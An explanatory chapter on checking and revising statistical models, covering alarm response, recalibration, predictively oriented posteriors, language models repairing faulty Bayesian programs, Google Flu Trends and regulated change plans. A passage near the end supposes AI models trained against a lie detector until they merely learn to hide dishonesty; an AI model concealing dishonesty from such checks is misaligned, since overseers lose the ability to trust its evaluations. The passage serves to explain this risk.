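The hospital can often do better by investigating first. Suppose a needless revision costs £10,000 and a failed model costs £100,000 a week. Revising after every alarm would waste about £7,300 per alarm on average. Suppose also that a one-day investigation costs £1,000 and shows whether the model has failed. Leaving a failed model running for that extra day would add an average of about £3,800 per alarm. The total of £4,800 is less than £7,300, so the hospital should investigate. If a failed model cost £300,000 a week, the extra day would be too expensive, unless doctors could manage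 without the model during the investigation.

A needless revision can also make a model worse. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn that frequent updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned about rare diseases or particular groups of patients. In Han and Qu's forecasting system, the automatic response to alarms did more damage than the changes in the data did.

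### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|
| Investigate | An alarm that nobody has explained |
| Fall back on an older model, a simple rule or human judgement | Errors that could do serious harm before anyone finds the cause |
| Widen the stated uncertainty | Errors larger than forecast but in no consistent direction, and no better model yet |
| Refit or recalibrate | A good fit to old data and a poor fit to new data, which refitting cures |
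| Change the model's form | A poor fit to the data used for fitting, or a misfit that returns whenever the inputs move |

An investigation should start with the data and the computation, since a broken sensor or a sampler that stopped early can be mistaken for a bad model. Guan and colleagues criticize most correction methods for applying the same fix whatever the cause, which they compare to treating a patient without a diagnosis. They describe a pneumonia model that did worse at a new hospital. A causal analysis traced the problem to the new hospital's different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. More data from the old hospital would not have revealed this difference.

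They cite the University of Michigan Hospital as an example of falling back. It switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 because a change in its patients had led to spurious alerts.

Widening the uncertainty is appropriate when a shop's daily sales vary twice as much as its model predicts. The owner can double the forecast's standard deviation immediately and look for the reason later. If the forecasts were instead always 20 items too high, wider intervals would contain more of the outcomes, but she would still order too much stock.

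Recalibration changes a model's predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. Suppose a sepsis model was developed at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis and is then used at one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, you only need to multiply the predicted odds by (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%, and 40% becomes 60%. Guan and colleagues cite two studies of clinical models in which simple recalibration was usually enough. One of the studies found that only major shifts required full retraining.

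Recalibration can't help if the model now ranks patients wrongly, for example because a new microbe is most dangerous to people who used to be at low risk. The hospital then has to refit the model. In a study that Guan and colleagues describe, repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while a common measure of ranking accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was safer than updating on recent data alone. Doctors who trust a false positive may also record the diagnosis, which then becomes training data for the next version of the model.

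Refitting is the wrong response if the problem is the model's form, as with the clinic's Poisson model and the straight line fitted to a curve. Alarms that soon return after refitting are evidence against the model's form.

### Box's cycle

George Box thought of statistics as a cycle. The analyst proposes a model, estimates its parameters as if it were true, and then looks for signs that it is false. She uses what she finds to propose a new model, and the cycle starts again. Box described her as switching between two roles, the model's sponsor and its critic. Since he did not expect any model to be exactly true, the cycle ends when the remaining faults no longer matter for her purpose.

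Covington and Miller work through two rounds of such a cycle with a survey that asked 1,760 adolescents up to six times whether they smoked regularly. Their first model included only a constant tendency to smoke for each person. They found that its u-values depended strongly on the survey round and on whether the parents smoked, but found no dependence on sex. Their second model therefore included the round and the parents' smoking.

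The next checks found no sign that these two factors interacted, but the personal tendencies did not follow the normal distribution the model assumed. The third model divided people into two groups, each with its own normal distribution, and passed every check. The groups also made sense, since almost no one in one group smoked regularly during the study.

In this case, each failed check pointed to a specific change. When the checks covered a covariate the model lacked, the remedy was to add it. Checks on a distribution's shape give less guidance, because many distributions could replace the normal one.

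### When the check does not suggest a better model

An analyst may know that a model is wrong but not how to improve it. The ordinary posterior is then a poor basis for predictions, because it concentrates on the single closest parameter value, however bad that value is. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that keeps the model but distributes probability over its parameters differently.

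Both posteriors solve an optimisation problem. If Q is a candidate distribution over θ, the ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. The predictively oriented posterior, or PrO posterior, instead minimises

−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

The ordinary posterior and the PrO posterior differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. The ordinary posterior scores each parameter value's predictions and then averages the scores, so as data accumulate it puts nearly all its weight on the value with the best score. The PrO posterior averages the predictions first and then scores the result, so it can keep weight on several values if their mixture predicts better than any one of them.

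Suppose again that a café customer orders tea on 50 days out of 100 and the model allows only θ = 0.3 or θ = 0.8. The ordinary posterior is nearly certain of 0.3 and predicts tea 30% of the time. The PrO posterior gives about 60% of its weight to 0.3 and 40% to 0.8, so it predicts tea 50% of the time. More data would not change these weights much.

For the clinic, the ordinary posterior for λ has a standard deviation of 0.28 after 50 days, and it keeps shrinking as more days are recorded. In a mixture of Poisson distributions, the variance of the counts is the average rate plus the variance of the rates. Matching a mean of 4 and a variance of 10 therefore requires rates with a variance of 6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. With enough data, the PrO posterior would settle near that spread and give roughly the same predictions as a negative binomial model, even though nobody had proposed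 that model.

The PrO posterior can't repair every fault. If the model is a straight line with normal noise, the average prediction of any mixture of lines is also a straight line, so the PrO posterior can widen the forecast but can't make its average prediction curved. McLatchie and colleagues also point out that there is no simple rule for updating the PrO posterior when a new observation arrives, so a deployed system would have to recompute it from all the data.

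Comparing the two posteriors can reveal misspecification. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between the two posteriors' predictions, then simulate data from the fitted model to see how large a gap to expect if the model is right. They also tried an informal version on a simulated seismology problem, in which the speed of waves through the ground is inferred from travel times between 16 sensors. With the correct sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With wrong positions, they clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Computing both posteriors took about twice as long as computing one.

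Liu and colleagues argue that a failed posterior predictive check may leave the analyst with little guidance, whereas the PrO predictions are ready to use. But they admit that their comparison does not show which part of the model is wrong. That may not matter to someone who only needs forecasts, but a seismologist would still want to know that the sensors were in the wrong place.

### Automated repair

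Language models now write many statistical programs. A program can run without errors and still use the wrong model, such as a Poisson distribution for counts that vary too much. In June 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, tested whether statistical checks could find such faults and help a language model fix them. They used four diagnostics:

1. Posterior predictive checks on quantities such as the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros.
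2. Simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, refits the model, and checks whether the true values rank evenly among the posterior draws.
3. Sampler diagnostics, which show whether separate runs agree and whether the sampler ran into numerical trouble.
4. Held-out predictive density, the average log probability that the fitted model gives to data left out of the fit.

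The test set contained 200 faulty programs with 14 types of error, each paired with a correct program. All of them ran and passed ordinary software tests.

| Method | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0% | 0% |
| First three diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| With a simple classical regression for comparison | 68% | 2% |
| With the best of a small library of standard models for comparison | 78% | 2% |
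| With the correct program for comparison | 88% | 2% |

Held-out density has to be compared with something, and a real user would not have the correct program to compare against, so the realistic range is 62% to 78%. Posterior predictive checks alone caught 56% of the faults and flagged none of the correct programs. Simulation-based calibration alone flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance. Like the calibration tests for neural networks, it does not use the real data.

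Even with the correct program for comparison, the diagnostics caught only 26% of the programs that used the wrong formula to turn a linear score into a probability or a rate. These programs often matched the quantities that the checks measured. The diagnostics caught 56% of the programs that assumed a constant variance when the true variance drifted over time, and 80% of those that ignored differences between groups. Ignoring these differences can widen a model's predictions enough that the checks miss the error.

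In the repair experiments, a language model received a description of the task, a faulty program and some feedback, and had up to three attempts to fix the program. Xu and colleagues focused on faults that nobody could find from the code without the data. Across 228 matched trials, the language models fixed 46% of the programs when given the diagnostics, 36% when told only that the program might be wrong, and 27% when told that it had passed its software tests. Many of the models apparently left a program unchanged because they were told it had passed, although two of Google's Gemini models did better with that message than with no message.

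The benefit depended on the language model. The diagnostics raised GPT-5.1's successes from 4 of 12 to 11 of 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 9 to 12. The weakest models fixed almost nothing whatever information they were given, and GPT-5.5 fixed 10 of 12 with or without the diagnostics. More capable models may therefore gain less from this kind of feedback, at least on such standard faults.

Xu and colleagues then asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were misspecified, depending on the model that wrote them. The seven stronger models tried to repair their own 98 faulty programs:

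| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| Summary of the data | 46% |
| Only that the program might be wrong | 46% |
| Only that it passed its software tests | 36% |

This is good evidence that measuring the misfit helps more than general advice does. The 84% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because the check used to end the repairs included a comparison with the correct program. Without that comparison, a repair loop would more often stop at a program that is still wrong.

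An alarm is more likely to be correct here than in the hospital, because faults are common. If 30% of programs are faulty and the diagnostics catch 78% of them, a flagged program is faulty 94% of the time. But about 9% of the programs that pass are also faulty.

Knowing that a program is wrong is also easier than knowing why. A simple rule that guessed the type of error from the diagnostics was right 61% of the time, and its top two guesses included the right type 77% of the time. The rule often confused counts that vary too much with priors that are too narrow, because in both cases the simulated data vary less than the real data.

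### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to publish estimates of how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, based on what people searched for. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, so reliable estimates from searches would have given hospitals an early warning. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tested 50 million common queries and kept the 45 that together best matched the official figures. On held-out weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with those figures.

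The model failed within months. Its estimates were far too low when a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the correlation fell to 0.29 during this first wave. Google released a revised model that September. Its correlation for the same months was 0.95, but Google had used data from those months to make the revision, so this showed only that the new model could fit the data that the original had failed to predict.

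Later the estimates went wrong in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 and reached about twice the official figures in the winter of 2012–13. Their average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple forecast from the CDC's own earlier figures. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

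Part of the excess may come from healthy people who search for flu because it is in the news. Lazer and colleagues also suspect that Google's changes to its search engine contributed. The engine had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Such changes are a form of distribution shift, because they alter how searches relate to illness.

A simple monitor would have caught the problem early. Suppose a bettor stakes half her money every week that the next estimate will be too high, so her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if she is right and by 0.5 if she is wrong. The estimate was too low in only eight weeks of the whole period, so whatever order those weeks came in, her wealth would have passed 20 times its starting value within 30 weeks, around March 2012 and well before the worst winter. The bet is fair only if a sound model is equally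 likely to be too high or too low each week, whatever happened before, but an error that persists for months is worth investigating in any case.

Google revised the model again in 2013, added the CDC's figures to it in 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Changes planned in advance

A company that sells a medical device can't always revise its model as freely as Google did. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement protects patients from untested changes but also delays fixes. Many manufacturers face this problem, since the FDA had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues.

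Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release will not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

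Such plans suit recalibration and refitting better than changing the model's form. A manufacturer can specify in advance that it will retrain a sepsis model on each hospital's data and release the new version only if it catches a given share of cases, but it can't easily plan a response to a fault nobody has thought of yet. Setting the pass mark in advance also prevents the manufacturer from lowering it after seeing the results.

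### When revision aims at the check

After revising a model, an analyst usually repeats the check it failed. A pass is now weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because she chose the revision in order to pass.

Suppose the clinic's analyst notices only that the Poisson model predicts too few days without a missed appointment. She adds a parameter for the probability of an extra zero and refits. The new model matches the number of such days almost exactly, because the added parameter lets it fit that number directly. But its variance is only about 1.4 times its mean, while the ratio in the data is 2.5. If she had checked only the zeros, she would have kept a model that still badly underestimates how often many patients miss appointments on the same day.

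The same thing happens more slowly with held-out data. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a model on the same 500 held-out cases, and every variant, like the original, is right 80% of the time. Each measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the variants' errors are unrelated, the best will typically score about 84.5%, then fall back to 80% on new cases. Similar variants make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer can't tell from the score how much of the gain is luck.

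The problem is worst when a computer optimises directly against the check. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate AI models are honest, and a lie detector passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, 18 honest and 8 dishonest ones remain, so 69% of those are honest. If they instead train each failing model until it passes, and the training only teaches models to hide their dishonesty, all 100 pass but only 20% are honest.

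Training might also make some of the models honest, so 20% is not inevitable. The result depends on whether the fault is easier to remove than its signs, and the detector can't show which was removed. Discarding models that fail also has limits. If only 1% of candidates were honest, only 8% of those that passed would be. And if the developers study which methods produce models that pass and adapt their next attempts, they are again using the detector to guide training, though less directly.

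Fresh data are the simplest remedy, because observations that arrive after a revision can't have influenced it. The clinic would have to wait another 50 days to repeat its check with the same power. A developer can hold out several sets of data and use a new one for each major revision.

Alpha spending limits false alarms in a series of checks. The analyst chooses α, the total risk she will accept of ever rejecting a correct model, and divides it among the rounds so that α₁ + α₂ + … = α. For the smoking survey, Covington and Miller committed in advance to at most two rounds and set α at 0.2, with 0.1 for each round. An analyst who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can give round m the share α/(m(m + 1)), a rule that some monitors use to divide money among bettors.

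This limits only the chance of rejecting a correct model. It doesn't make a pass more convincing when the model was built to pass. The limit also no longer holds if the analyst chooses the tests for a round after looking for oddities in the same data.

Passing a check that guided the revision is weak evidence for the revised model, so the analyst can reserve other checks to test it. Before revising the model, she sets aside one or more test quantities or auxiliary predictions and doesn't look at them until the revision is finished. If the clinic's analyst had reserved the variance-to-mean ratio, she would have seen at once that her extra-zeros model failed. Developers can likewise keep one detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the model. If the model fails a reserved check and the analyst uses the result to guide the next revision, she needs a new check to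 test that revision.
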